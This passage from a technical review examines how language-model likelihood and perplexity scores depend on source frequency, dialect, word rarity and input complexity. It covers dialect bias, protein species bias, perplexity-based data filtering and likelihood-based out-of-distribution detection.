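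None of these experiments measures training frequency. Yang did not count the African American English in any model's training data and trained no models, and acknowledges that the experiments cannot identify when in training the differences arose. The likelihood gap is large and consistent, but its connection with the dialect's share of the data is an inference. (Reward models, which score answers during later training, showed no such consistency, and their preference between the dialects changed with the task.)

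### German dialects and learners' English

A dialect may score poorly because it departs from the standard, regardless of its frequency. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) give some evidence that dialect differs from other departures. They used GPT-4o to make literal standard German translations of 350 Wikipedia articles in seven German dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. A native speaker then checked and corrected the translations.

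Bui and colleagues mainly found that models given two writing samples tended to link the dialect writer with words such as "uneducated" and "careless". To test whether the models were only reacting to garbled text, they made a noisy version of each standard article. They gave each word a 50% chance of being changed, either by a wrong, missing or extra character or by a missing, extra or substituted word. The dialect articles had significantly lower perplexity than the noisy ones. The models still showed more bias against the dialect writer than against the writer of the noisy text for every trait except friendliness.

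Bui and colleagues conclude that the models seem familiar with the dialects. That is reasonable, but the comparison depends on how much noise they added. They chose 50% to give the noisy texts about as many tokens as the dialect texts, rather than to make the two equally far from standard German. In the English comparison, African American English had a much lower perplexity than text with 15% of its characters deleted, but a slightly higher perplexity than text with 5% of its characters replaced. Less noise might also have reversed the German result.

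The models may also have trained on these articles, since Wikipedia is a common source of training data, but they cannot have seen the noisy versions. Lower perplexity could then reflect familiarity with the articles as well as with the dialects. Either way, the bias results show that a better likelihood score does not guarantee better treatment.

The texts in these studies differ in wording, so some difference in predictability always remains. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, avoided this problem by scoring the same text repeatedly and changing only what came before it. For each candidate language, they began an English learner's essay with a sentence naming that language as the writer's first, then summed the log probabilities of the essay's own tokens. They chose the language that gave the highest total.

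Using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the method correctly identified the writer's first language for 96.0% of 900 essays from an English exam and 92.0% of 450 essays from another collection. Random guessing among the nine candidate languages would be right 11% of the time. On 270 transcripts of spoken English, with six candidate languages, the accuracy was 84.1%. Uluslu and colleagues had masked personal names, places, nationalities and non-English words to make the first language harder to infer from an essay's content, such as a mention of growing up in Istanbul.

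Because the essay stays the same, so do its length, tokens and word frequencies. In the identity that splits a log probability into word frequency and PMI, the frequency terms cancel and only the PMI changes. The differences in score therefore reflect the model's information about how speakers of each language write English, and perhaps about the subjects they choose. Accuracy often rose most between the first 50 and the first 150 words, as we would expect if each distinctive phrase adds evidence about the source. The probabilities also contained information missing from the model's own answers. When Uluslu and colleagues asked a smaller Llama model to name the writer's first language, it was right about half as often as their method was with the same model.

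So a general-purpose model can distinguish sources much more finely than "standard" and "dialect", and its probabilities depend on which source the context suggests. But the experiment compares different prompts for the same essay, so it does not show that one group's essays would get worse raw scores than another's. It also does not measure how much English written by learners from each background was in the training data. The models may have seen some of the exam essays, although the other two collections were not public when Meta released the models.

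### Rare words in the same constructions

Researchers can manipulate word frequency more easily than dialect because they can swap words within a fixed sentence pattern. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) did this with BLiMP, an established test of 67 English constructions. Each item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect version of it, like the pairs Hu and colleagues used. For every construction, White and Arase generated 1,000 new pairs with common nouns, verbs and adjectives, 1,000 with rare ones and 1,000 with very rare ones.

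| | Common | Rare | Very rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median word frequency, per million words | 11 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Tokens per sentence | 9.7 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Neighbouring word pairs absent from a large English corpus | 17.7% | 71.3% | 86.3% |
| Pairs in which the correct sentence scores higher | 77.5% | 76.9% | 76.0% |
| Average advantage of the correct sentence | 2.70 | 2.67 | 2.62 |

The figures in the last two rows are averages over seven base models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Depending on the model, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the common to the very rare words.

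The probability of the sentences themselves fell much further. The average log probability per word dropped by 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest. The sentences average about eight words, so the drop is about 20 nats per sentence, assuming natural logarithms. A grammatical error lowers a sentence's log probability by less than 3 nats on average. A filter with a fixed threshold would therefore depend far more on a sentence's vocabulary than on its grammar, while a comparison within pairs would be almost unaffected by word frequency.

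We can check this drop against the identity from the previous section. On average, the very rare words are about 150 times less frequent than the common ones, which lowers the log probability of each by 5.0 nats if PMI stays the same. White and Arase varied about 43% of the words in each sentence, so frequency alone should lower the average by about 2.2 nats per word. The observed drop is 2.58, but it compares the two ends of the frequency range, which are probably somewhat farther apart than the group averages. The agreement is only approximate, but it suggests that context did little to make up for the rarity of the words, since nothing in a short, isolated sentence makes "songster" or "galangals" likely.

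This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation because White and Arase chose the words themselves. But the very rare words also split into more tokens and produced stranger combinations, both of which could lower the score. The frequencies come from the wordfreq package, not from any model's training data. The sentences match in grammar but not in meaning, since those with rare words describe different events.

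Overall accuracy fell only slightly as words became rarer, but it fell more in constructions that require knowledge of a particular word. For example, to tell that "readjust" can be passive and "flounce" cannot, a model has to know that only "readjust" can take an object. Across six models, average accuracy on one type of passive fell by 14.1 points from the common to the very rare words. Average accuracy rose by 9.1 points in sentences where a distracting noun separates the verb from the subject it must agree with, perhaps because rare words remove some familiar but misleading combinations.

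People had trouble with some of the same sentences. White and Arase showed three native speakers 720 pairs, mostly from constructions on which the models got worse. For those constructions, the speakers could not decide on 15.6% of the pairs with common words and 32.5% of those with very rare words. When they did decide, their accuracy fell from 97.7% to 87.7%. Part of the models' decline therefore comes from test items that are unclear or use words that even fluent speakers do not know. The models still declined, but by less, when the test included only items on which at least two speakers agreed with the intended answer.

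The choice of scoring model can matter more than word frequency. The base version of Gemma 4 31B gave the correct sentence the higher probability in 77.4% of pairs, but the instruction-tuned version did so in only 58.9%. When White and Arase instead asked the tuned model whether each sentence was acceptable and compared its probabilities of answering "Yes", it got 88.3% of pairs right. Instruction tuning had made the likelihood of a bare sentence a much worse measure of grammar, even though the model could still usually identify the correct sentence when asked.

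Momen and Zarrieß counted words in their models' training data, though they did not match content. In their metaphor study, word frequency predicted people's novelty ratings better than surprisal from even the smallest Pythia model, and the gap was wider for the larger models. In the largest, the correlation between surprisal and the ratings was only 0.31. Frequency had an AUROC of 0.90 for picking out the 353 metaphors that raters considered novel, compared with 0.83 for surprisal from the smallest model and 0.75 for surprisal from the largest.

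Surprisal did not predict novelty better than word frequency at any of the 154 points tested in the smallest model's training, even though the frequency counts included only words the model had seen by then. The text from two training steps was enough for the counts to predict novelty about as well as they ever did.

These correlations do not establish that rare words make a metaphor seem novel. Writers inventing a metaphor may reach for an unusual word, so the rarity may partly result from the novelty. Raters may also mistake an unfamiliar word for an original use of it. One could separate these explanations by expressing the same metaphor with a common word and with a rare synonym, then checking whether the ratings and the surprisal change together.

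### Species in protein models

Proteins provide naturally matched content because many species have their own version of the same protein, with small differences in the sequence. Biologists write a protein, which is a chain of amino acids, as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. Protein language models learn from large databases of these strings much as other language models learn from text. Biologists have sequenced some species far more than others, so species is a source in the same sense as a dialect or a website.

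Frances Ding and Jacob Steinhardt used these versions to study species bias in a 2024 paper, *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling across the tree of life*. They gave each species an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. A species gains points when the model assigns its version of a protein a higher likelihood than another species' version. Ding and Steinhardt linked the bias to uneven coverage of species in protein databases. Gordon, Lu and Abbeel (2025) describe the method and main results in *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference*.

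The bias matters because protein designers often use likelihood to choose changes that will make a protein work better. Ding and Steinhardt found that models did poorly on design tasks involving species with low likelihoods, and often changed the proteins back towards the versions found in over-represented relatives. If a designer starts with an enzyme from a hot-spring microbe, changes that raise its likelihood could make it more like the enzymes of common bacteria, and it could lose the heat tolerance that made it useful. Similarly, a dialect text could lose its dialect features if an editor kept replacing words with more probable ones.

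Matched proteins have the same limitation as matched texts, because species differ in more ways than how often biologists have sequenced them. Gordon and colleagues looked more closely at what raises a protein's likelihood, and at when likelihood is a useful guide. They used laboratory data from 217 experiments, each of which started with one protein and measured how well many mutated versions of it worked. A model can predict the effect of a mutation by comparing the new amino acid with the original one, given the rest of the protein, and adding up the differences over all the changed positions:

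score = Σ [log P(new amino acid | rest) − log P(original amino acid | rest)]

Comparing a mutant's likelihood with the original protein's is itself a matched comparison. The two share nearly all of their sequence, so a general penalty for an unfamiliar protein should mostly cancel. Yet the models ranked mutations less accurately when the original protein had a low likelihood. Subtracting one score from the other can remove a rare source's effect on the level of the score, but it doesn't correct errors that arise because the model learned too little about that source.

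Accuracy improved as likelihood rose, but in the larger models it fell again for proteins whose amino acids had probabilities close to 1. Gordon and colleagues suggest that these models may have overfitted parts of their training data. A model that has almost memorised a protein assigns every mutation a very low probability, and the differences between those probabilities may be a poor guide to which mutants work.

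To connect likelihoods with particular training data, they used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had slightly more weight. For each of four proteins, including the green fluorescent protein that biologists use as a marker, a few training sequences had far more influence than the rest. A standard search for similar sequences found some of the most influential ones. In another test, they treated mutants as training examples. Mutants that differed more from the original protein tended to have less influence on its likelihood.

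This suggests that a protein's likelihood depends mainly on how many of its close relatives are in the data, and less directly on how many sequences come from its species. A rarely sequenced species could still score well if biologists had studied its near relatives thoroughly, much as a small dialect might benefit from a large neighbouring one. However, influence functions are only approximations, and Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these functions are sensitive to details such as a network's depth and width.

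Their last experiment comes closest to retraining a model with a different share of a source. For each of the 217 proteins, they further trained a copy of ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million parameters, on up to 1,000 similar sequences, then predicted the effects of the same mutations again. Predictions tended to improve for proteins that started with a low likelihood and to get worse for those that started with a high one. More training strengthened both effects.

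| Further training on similar sequences | Average correlation with laboratory results |
|---|---|
| None | 0.419 |
| Only for proteins with an average log probability below −1.4 | 0.443 |
| For all proteins | 0.377 |

An average log probability of −1.4 per amino acid corresponds to a perplexity of about 4, whereas a model that guessed evenly among the 20 amino acids would have a perplexity of 20. Gordon and colleagues picked this cutoff from 11 candidates because it gave the best results on the same 217 experiments, so the improvement would probably be somewhat smaller on new proteins.

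Because the researchers changed the training data themselves, their result is better evidence of cause than a comparison between existing models. It shows that a shortage of related sequences was making predictions less accurate for at least some low-likelihood proteins. But the extra training increased both the proportion of related sequences and the total number the model had seen, so we can't tell which made the difference. The researchers also measured the accuracy of the predictions, not the size of the likelihood penalty.

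## Filtering training data by perplexity

Gordon and colleagues changed a model's training data and observed how its predictions changed. Data filters instead use a model's scores to choose training data. A developer trains a small model, uses it to compute the perplexity of every document in a web crawl, and deletes the documents at one or both ends of the ranking. A larger model is then trained on the rest. If rare sources score badly, the filter makes them even rarer, and the larger model has even less chance to learn them.

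The developer has to choose what to train the scoring model on. If it is trained on Wikipedia, a kind of writing that makes up half the web can still score badly. Seo and colleagues instead train the scoring model on a random sample of the corpus it will filter, following an approach from *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024). A source's score then depends more on its share of that corpus than on its similarity to an encyclopedia.

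### Wikipedia as the standard

Wenzek and colleagues built CCNet's scoring models from 5-grams, so each model predicts a token from the four before it, using counts from Wikipedia. When Wikipedia doesn't contain a sequence, the model falls back on shorter ones and finally on single tokens. The score of a text full of phrases that aren't in Wikipedia therefore depends heavily on how widespread its individual words are there. This helps explain why valid blog comments and forum posts landed alongside keyword lists in the worst-scoring third, which Wenzek and colleagues chose to keep.

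They also set separate thresholds for each language. Perplexities clustered tightly in some languages and spread widely in others, which they attributed to the size of each Wikipedia rather than to the quality of the web pages. The English model, for example, learned from about 45 times as much text as the Gujarati one. Splitting each language into equal thirds meant that no language could end up entirely in the worst group. Within English, however, forum posts still competed with news articles under one threshold. (A developer could give forums their own threshold too, but would first have to identify them.)

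Text that ranked higher did tend to be more useful for training, though even the worst third had considerable value. Wenzek and colleagues trained word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, on each third separately and tested them on analogy questions. In English, accuracy was 77.9% for the best third, 74.2% for the middle third and 62.0% for the worst. In Polish, the figures were 65.3%, 62.8% and 59.9%.

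*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined whose pages such a filter favours, using 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page. It used that page to identify the site's topic and, for individuals, the owner's occupation, then ran ten filters, including a copy of CCNet's perplexity filter, on another page from the same site. When the perplexity filter removed the worst-scoring 10% of all pages, it removed 24% of the pages from fashion sites and 23% from online stores. When it kept only the best 10%, it kept 24% of the pages from legal sites and 20% from research and university sites. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly worse.

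Although the perplexity filter used a Wikipedia model, its scores only weakly tracked how much a topic's pages resembled Wikipedia. Lucy and colleagues had also trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia articles from ordinary web pages, and across 50 topics the rank correlation between its average scores and the perplexity filter's was 0.38. The perplexity filter's correlation with a program that detects whether a page is in English was much higher, at 0.86. When the researchers read pages from some of the topics that scored worst, they found many lists of product names and specifications.

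The perplexity filter seems to respond largely to whether a page consists of ordinary English sentences. A list of product names scores badly because the names are rare and the surrounding text doesn't make them predictable, and these results can't separate the two effects. The results also complicate the idea that perplexity simply gives worse scores to informal writing. Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better than individuals because they can afford editors, but all the filters tended to favour individuals' pages.

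### A filter made only of word frequencies

Seo and colleagues went to the opposite extreme from a model that reads context. Their prior-based filter uses nothing except p(x), the frequency of token x in the corpus. For each document d, it computes an average and a spread:

μ(d) = mean of log p(x) over the tokens in d

σ(d) = standard deviation of p(x) over the tokens in d

The filter finds the median of each quantity across the corpus and measures how far each document lies from it:

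δμ(d) = |μ(d) − median μ|

δσ(d) = |σ(d) − median σ|

It then discards the documents with the largest distances, taking equal numbers by each measure, until the corpus has shrunk to the desired size.

A log-likelihood consists of PMI and μ, the word-frequency term introduced earlier. This filter averages μ over the document. Unlike a perplexity filter, which uses both terms, it ignores how well each word fits its context.

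The reasoning comes from linguistics. Well-formed prose mixes grammatical words such as "the" and "is" with nouns and verbs in fairly steady proportions, and the grammatical words are much more frequent. A page of blank lines has an unusually high μ, because line breaks are among the most common tokens, while a page of stray symbols has a very low one. The spread, σ, identifies lists of nouns. It uses plain probabilities instead of logarithms, so very common words dominate it. If two of ten tokens are "the", with a frequency of 0.05, and the rest are rare, σ is about 0.02. For ten rare nouns, it is close to zero.

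Seo and colleagues compared the two approaches on 600,000 documents from Dolma, an open and mostly English training corpus. For each measure, they selected the highest 5% and lowest 5% of documents. Nearly 50% of the documents selected by perplexity were also selected by μ, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The overlap with σ was smaller.

But documents that are extreme by both measures may not be extreme in the same direction. In another comparison, Seo and colleagues took the thousand documents at each end of the μ ranking and left out the ten most extreme values in each group. The two groups had average perplexities of 1.4 and 9.0, while documents in the middle averaged about 35. Both very common and very rare tokens therefore tended to appear in text that was easier to predict than ordinary prose. A filter that deleted only high-perplexity documents would probably have kept many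 of the pages full of rare tokens.

For each filter, they next trained models on the half of a 6.3-billion-token Dolma sample that the filter selected. Scores in the table run from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy. The symbolic tasks involve mathematics, code and similar material.

| Filter | 20 benchmarks, 1.5 billion parameters | Symbolic tasks, 1.5 billion parameters | 20 benchmarks, 137 million parameters | Filtering time |
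|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 13.22 | 4.96 | – |
| Quality classifier | 7.09 | 11.93 | 5.39 | 3.6 hours |
| Comparison with a reference collection | 7.56 | 12.67 | 5.60 | 4 hours |
| Perplexity | 8.22 | 7.91 | 5.26 | 216 GPU-hours |
| Word frequency | 9.20 | 11.13 | 6.65 | 0.25 hours |

The overall score is an equally weighted average of five task categories. The word-frequency filter had the best overall score at both model sizes. It took about 15 minutes because it only counts tokens, and it can estimate their frequencies from a tenth of the corpus. The perplexity filter took 160 GPU-hours to train its scoring model and another 56 to score the documents. All the scores are low, as expected for small models with little training, but Seo and colleagues found that the word-frequency filter also beat the perplexity filter in a 3-billion-parameter model with up to twice as much training.

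Perplexity filtering raised the larger model's overall average from 5.78 to 8.22 but cut its score on symbolic tasks from 13.22 to 7.91. Programming code makes up 13.4% of Dolma, and Seo and colleagues suggest that the filter failed to preserve small, unusual sources. But code is often very regular, and the filter removed text from both ends of the perplexity ranking, so it could instead have dropped code for being too predictable.

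They have clearer evidence that, in their own filter, the choice of text for counting words changed which skills the model learned. When they mixed in an equal amount of code while estimating word frequencies, then filtered the same corpus as before, the symbolic score rose from 11.13 to 12.22. The overall score also rose, to 9.48, but the language-understanding score fell from 10.31 to 8.97.

### Adding Chinese to an English corpus

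Seo and colleagues mixed Chinese Wikipedia text into Dolma in different proportions, recalculated the word frequencies for each mixture, and flagged the 5% of documents with the highest μ and the 5% with the lowest. The filter flagged nearly all of the Chinese text when its volume was 1% of the English, but only about 10% of it once the proportion passed 20%, no more than a random choice would.

This follows from the formula. At 1 part Chinese to 100 parts English, Chinese is 1/101 of the corpus, so a token that occurs only in Chinese has a log frequency 4.6 nats lower than it would in an all-Chinese corpus. At 20 parts to 100, the reduction is only 1.8 nats. The filter ignores context, so it applies the same reduction to every such token, and the reduction doesn't shrink in longer documents.

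Part of the decline also arises because the filter flags a fixed 10% of the combined corpus, so it cannot reject all of a source that makes up more than that. The table shows their results for Turkish and the largest share of the Turkish text that could fit into the lowest 5% of the combined corpus.

| Turkish per 100 parts English | Turkish text flagged | Most that the lowest 5% could hold |
|---|---|---|
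| 1 | 50.4% | 100% |
| 5 | 27.8% | 100% |
| 10 | 24.5% | 55% |
| 20 | 19.8% | 30% |
| 100 | 13.4% | 10% |

The limit can't explain the drop from 50.4% to 27.8%, since there was still room for all the Turkish text. But it would have lowered the later figures somewhat even if Turkish had remained the strangest text in the corpus. Turkish was easier to predict than Chinese from the start, probably because it shares an alphabet with English and therefore many tokens.

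The experiment shows that increasing the amount of one kind of text caused a filter based on word frequency to go from almost certainly rejecting that text to treating it like ordinary text. Seo and colleagues computed no perplexities for the mixtures, so whether a perplexity filter would do the same remains unknown.

For an ideal model that uses context, the 4.6 nats would be added to the loss at most once per document, or 0.009 per token in the 512-token blocks that Seo and colleagues used for training. A real model's estimation gap could be very large, though, if it had seen little Chinese. Tokenization could have the opposite effect by splitting each character into several predictable pieces, as it probably did for Yang's Khmer translations. Finding out which effect is larger would require training a scoring model on each mixture and testing all of them on the same unseen Chinese text.

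### Whether perplexity finds harmful content

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) tested whether removing low-quality pages would also remove harmful ones. They used 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies much of the training data for language models. They scored the pages with CCNet's method, divided them into thirds by score, and compared the thirds using word lists and two hate-speech classifiers, HateSonar and DELIMIT.

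| Sign of harmful content | All pages | Lowest-perplexity third | Highest-perplexity third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more sexual terms | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% |
| Three or more sexual terms | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% |
| Three or more hate terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| Flagged by HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| Flagged by DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |

Deleting the third of the corpus with the worst perplexity would reduce the proportion of pages with at least three sexual terms from 1.36% to about 0.5%. But it would only reduce the proportion flagged by HateSonar from 4.0% to 3.5%, and by DELIMIT from 5.2% to 5.0%. Perplexity had a low correlation with every detector tested.

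The contrast makes sense if sexual pages often consist of keywords and links, while much hate speech is written in fluent sentences. Luccioni and Viviano found that HateSonar flagged debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories, which can use the same grammar and much of the same vocabulary as a history article. The detectors make errors and often disagreed about which pages were hateful, so some of the low correlation may be due to detector error. Even so, DELIMIT flagged slightly more pages in the "best" third than in the worst.

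Newer research has mostly looked at other kinds of filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filters on Common Crawl. The filters were word lists, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers, and none used perplexity. The study measured which people's names disappeared with the deleted text. One common word list removed 4.2% of the text mentioning Western women and 2.3% of the text mentioning Western men. A quality classifier trained to prefer pages linked by Reddit users showed the opposite pattern, removing 33.1% for the women and 44.6% for the men. Since the direction of the bias depends on the type of filter, we can't assume that a perplexity filter shares the biases of either.

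### African American Language

Yang's comparison of African American and standard English did not establish how much of the dialect the models had seen. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) estimated its share in 12 open training corpora, using the broader term African American Language. Their classifier labeled as few as 0.007% of documents as African American Language in one general-purpose corpus and 0.18% in another. Even at the smaller share, the source prior adds at most 0.02 nats per token on a 500-token page, which is too little to explain a substantial penalty from a perplexity filter.

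They then tested 16 automated filters on documents from RedPajama-v2, a large and lightly filtered web corpus. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English, their term for the variety usual in schools and newspapers. Two of the other three were classifiers that use Wikipedia as the standard for good writing. Only one of the 16 filters uses perplexity, computed by a simple model trained on Wikipedia, so the count of 13 is evidence about classifiers and automated raters and almost no evidence about perplexity. The other 15 filters are a language detector, a toxicity classifier, seven classifiers that compare a page with some preferred collection, and six scores based directly or indirectly on a large model's quality ratings.

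The comparison also did not control for content. The standard documents were longer on average, and many of the supposed dialect documents may not have been in the dialect. When three native speakers read a sample from C4, another web corpus, they found features of African American Language in only 23% of the texts that the classifier had given at least a 90% probability of being in the dialect. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. A filter that correctly removed this spam could therefore appear biased against the dialect.

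Word blocklists remove pages without using perplexity. C4, for example, excludes every page that contains a word from a list of mostly obscene terms. We calculate from the document counts in Deas and colleagues that this removed about 37% of the documents their classifier labelled as African American Language, but less than 8% of documents overall. Correcting perplexity for frequency would not reduce this loss.

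### The case for filtering

Perplexity filters remain in use because models trained on filtered data often do better. Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023) found in *When Less is More* that ranking documents by perplexity worked better than two more elaborate measures of a document's value. A model trained on the half of a dataset selected by perplexity had 1% better perplexity on test data than one trained on all of it. Ankner and colleagues used small models to score the data, which improved the benchmark performance of a 3-billion-parameter model by up to 2.04 points and matched the performance of unfiltered training with up to 1.45 times fewer steps.

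These are real savings, but such averages barely change when a model gets worse on rare sources. Suppose a dialect makes up 0.1% of the test data, and filtering raises the loss on it by one nat per token. The average loss rises by 0.001 nats, which worsens overall perplexity by 0.1%. A 1% improvement on the rest of the data would hide that.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that any filter risks losing valuable minority data, and they tested how easily theirs would reject a document for using specialist terms. They took 1,000 typical documents of 512 tokens and inserted invented words built from very rare tokens. With seven insertions, 98% of the documents still fell within the middle half of the corpus, and with nine, 67% did. For comparison, a Wikipedia article's title appears in its text about once every 512 tokens. This suggests that the filter would keep an ordinary article about an obscure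 subject. It is weaker evidence for a research paper with dozens of technical terms, or for a dialect whose spellings differ throughout, particularly since the test documents all started close to the median.

They also argue that some minority text should be removed. If a corpus contains only a little Chinese, a model can't learn the language from it, and the Chinese pages are no more useful than noise. Once there is enough to learn from, their filter starts to keep it. On this view, the mixing experiment shows the filter working properly, because it tracks what a model can learn. Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies partly support this. Their small model learned almost nothing from a source that made up less than a certain share of the data, however long it trained.

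But Seo and colleagues did not train models on the mixtures to see when the models began to learn Chinese. Word frequency measures only a source's share, while learning also depends on the amount of text and the size of the model. One per cent of a trillion-token corpus is 10 billion tokens, more than the entire corpus in their main experiments. Their filter would treat Chinese at that share the same whether it was 10 billion tokens or 10 thousand.

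The argument is even weaker for a dialect, because a model already trained on standard English has much less left to learn. Low-likelihood text is sometimes the text that would improve a model most. In Gordon and colleagues' protein experiments, low-likelihood proteins tended to benefit from further training on related sequences, and a likelihood filter might well have discarded those related sequences.

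## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

Low-likelihood text may be worth training on, but a deployed system has to respond to it immediately. To build a basic out-of-distribution detector, a developer fits a model p to examples of the inputs the system should handle and chooses a threshold. The detector then flags any input x if log p(x) is below the threshold.

The score is supposed to reflect an input's rarity here, but it also depends on how simple and long the input is and which letters it contains. These can affect the score more than rarity does.

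### Why house numbers outscored the training photographs

The best-known failure comes from image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the model Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things such as dogs, horses and trucks. They then scored new CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. The house numbers should have scored worse because the training data contained none, but they did not.

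The model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs, at 2.389 bits per dimension against 3.464. This unit is the negative log-likelihood in base 2, divided by the number of colour values in the image, so lower means more probable. Each image has 3,072 colour values, which makes the average gap about 3,300 bits per image. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Two other types of model also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs, as did an average over five Glow models. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

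Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain this with a standard identity. Let q be the true distribution of the inputs and p the model. For any input x,

log p(x) = log q(x) − log(q(x)/p(x))

Averaging over inputs drawn from q gives

average log p(x) = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p)

H(q), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the inputs are, and KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the model fits them. Pan and colleagues split a model's average loss into the same two parts. A detector needs the divergence, but the likelihood score also contains the entropy. Suppose, with invented figures, that photographs have an entropy of 3.2 bits per dimension and a divergence of 0.3, while house numbers have an entropy of 1.4 and a divergence of 1.0. The model fits the house numbers much worse, yet their average loss is only 2.4 bits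 per dimension, compared with 3.5 for the photographs.

Even a perfect model can assign higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution inputs than to its training data. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives the example of training data that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the out-of-distribution data have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.1. They cluster where the training density is highest, so their average log density under the model is −0.92, compared with −1.42 for the training data. A detector that flags low density would have an AUROC of about 0.06.

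The house-number result comes from image complexity, not training frequency. The training data contained no house numbers, so their rarity could only have lowered their score. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) varied complexity alone by averaging the colours in images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was one flat colour. None of these images resembled the training photographs, but their likelihood rose steadily as they became simpler. Across 12 image collections, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed file size was stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10.

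The choice of training data can have surprisingly little effect on likelihood rankings. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) trained Glow and a diffusion model on each of four image collections in turn. Each model ranked the collections by likelihood in much the same order, whichever one it had been trained on.

Entropy may not be the whole explanation. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure entropy. They point out that if photographs and house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of the photographs would give house numbers a likelihood of zero, so the real models must have fitted the photographs imperfectly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that models of Glow's type learn relationships between neighbouring pixels, which are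 much the same in many kinds of image.

### Unknown bacteria and the letters G and C

Letter frequency matters more in an example from genetics. A program that identifies bacteria from DNA can recognise only the classes it was trained on, and may confidently assign a newly discovered bacterium to one of them. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether likelihood could catch such cases. They trained a model on DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. Each fragment was 250 bases long (the letters A, C, G and T), and the model predicted each letter from the ones before it, as a language model does. They then tested it on fragments from the same ten classes and from 60 classes discovered after 2016.

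The likelihood scores of known and unknown bacteria largely overlapped, with an AUROC of 0.626. Ren and colleagues found that the score depended heavily on GC-content, the percentage of DNA letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. An unknown bacterium could score well just because its DNA was rich in G and C.

GC-content is the DNA equivalent of word frequency. Suppose 60% of the letters in the training data are G or C, split evenly, so that G and C each have a frequency of 0.3 and A and T each have 0.2. Under a model that knows only these frequencies, a 250-letter fragment with 70% GC-content scores 30 nats better than one with 40%, whatever species they come from. (Complexity may contribute too, since a fragment made mostly of two letters is easier to predict than one that uses all four equally.)

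To correct for this, Ren and colleagues compare the likelihood with that of a second model. They assume that each input consists of a background part, x_B, which follows general statistics such as GC-content, and a semantic part, x_S, which contains patterns specific to the known classes. If the two parts are independent, the likelihood is a product:

p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S)

Nobody knows which letters belong to which part, so it is not possible to score x_S alone. Instead, the researchers train a background model, p₀, on damaged copies of the same training data. At each position, with a probability that usually works best between 10% and 20%, they replace the letter with one of the other three at random. The damage breaks up the specific patterns but leaves much of the overall composition intact. The score is the log of the likelihood ratio:

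LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Substituting the two parts gives

LLR(x) = [log p(x_B) − log p₀(x_B)] + [log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)]

If both models have learned the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero and drops out:

LLR(x) ≈ log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)

The ratio is useful only if the main model also predicts the specific patterns of the known classes better than the background model does. Known bacteria then get a high ratio, while unknown ones, whose patterns neither model has learned, get a ratio near zero. The calculation subtracts the background model's entire score from the main model's, so it doesn't need to separate the background part of a score from the class-specific part.

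The assumption about the background holds only approximately, because random replacement pulls GC-content towards 50%. In the example above, replacing 20% of the letters lowers the GC-content of the training data from 60% to 57.3%. A background model that knows only letter frequencies would then give the GC-rich fragment an advantage of 22 nats, so subtracting the background score would remove about three-quarters of the original 30-nat advantage. Replacing fewer letters would keep the GC-content closer to that of the training data but would leave more of the specific patterns in the copies.

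| Score | AUROC | False positive rate at a true positive rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.626 | 66% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.732 | 53% |
| Likelihood ratio with a regularised background model | 0.755 | 47% |

Regularisation is a training penalty that keeps a model's weights small, which here discourages the background model from memorising specific patterns. The ratio did better than every alternative Ren and colleagues tried, including a group of 20 classifiers with an AUROC of 0.695, and it was roughly independent of GC-content. It was still far from reliable, particularly for unknown bacteria closely related to the known ones. Ren and colleagues used 60 other classes, discovered between 2011 and 2016, to choose settings such as the amount of damage. A developer with no examples of unfamiliar inputs would have to simulate some to choose these settings.

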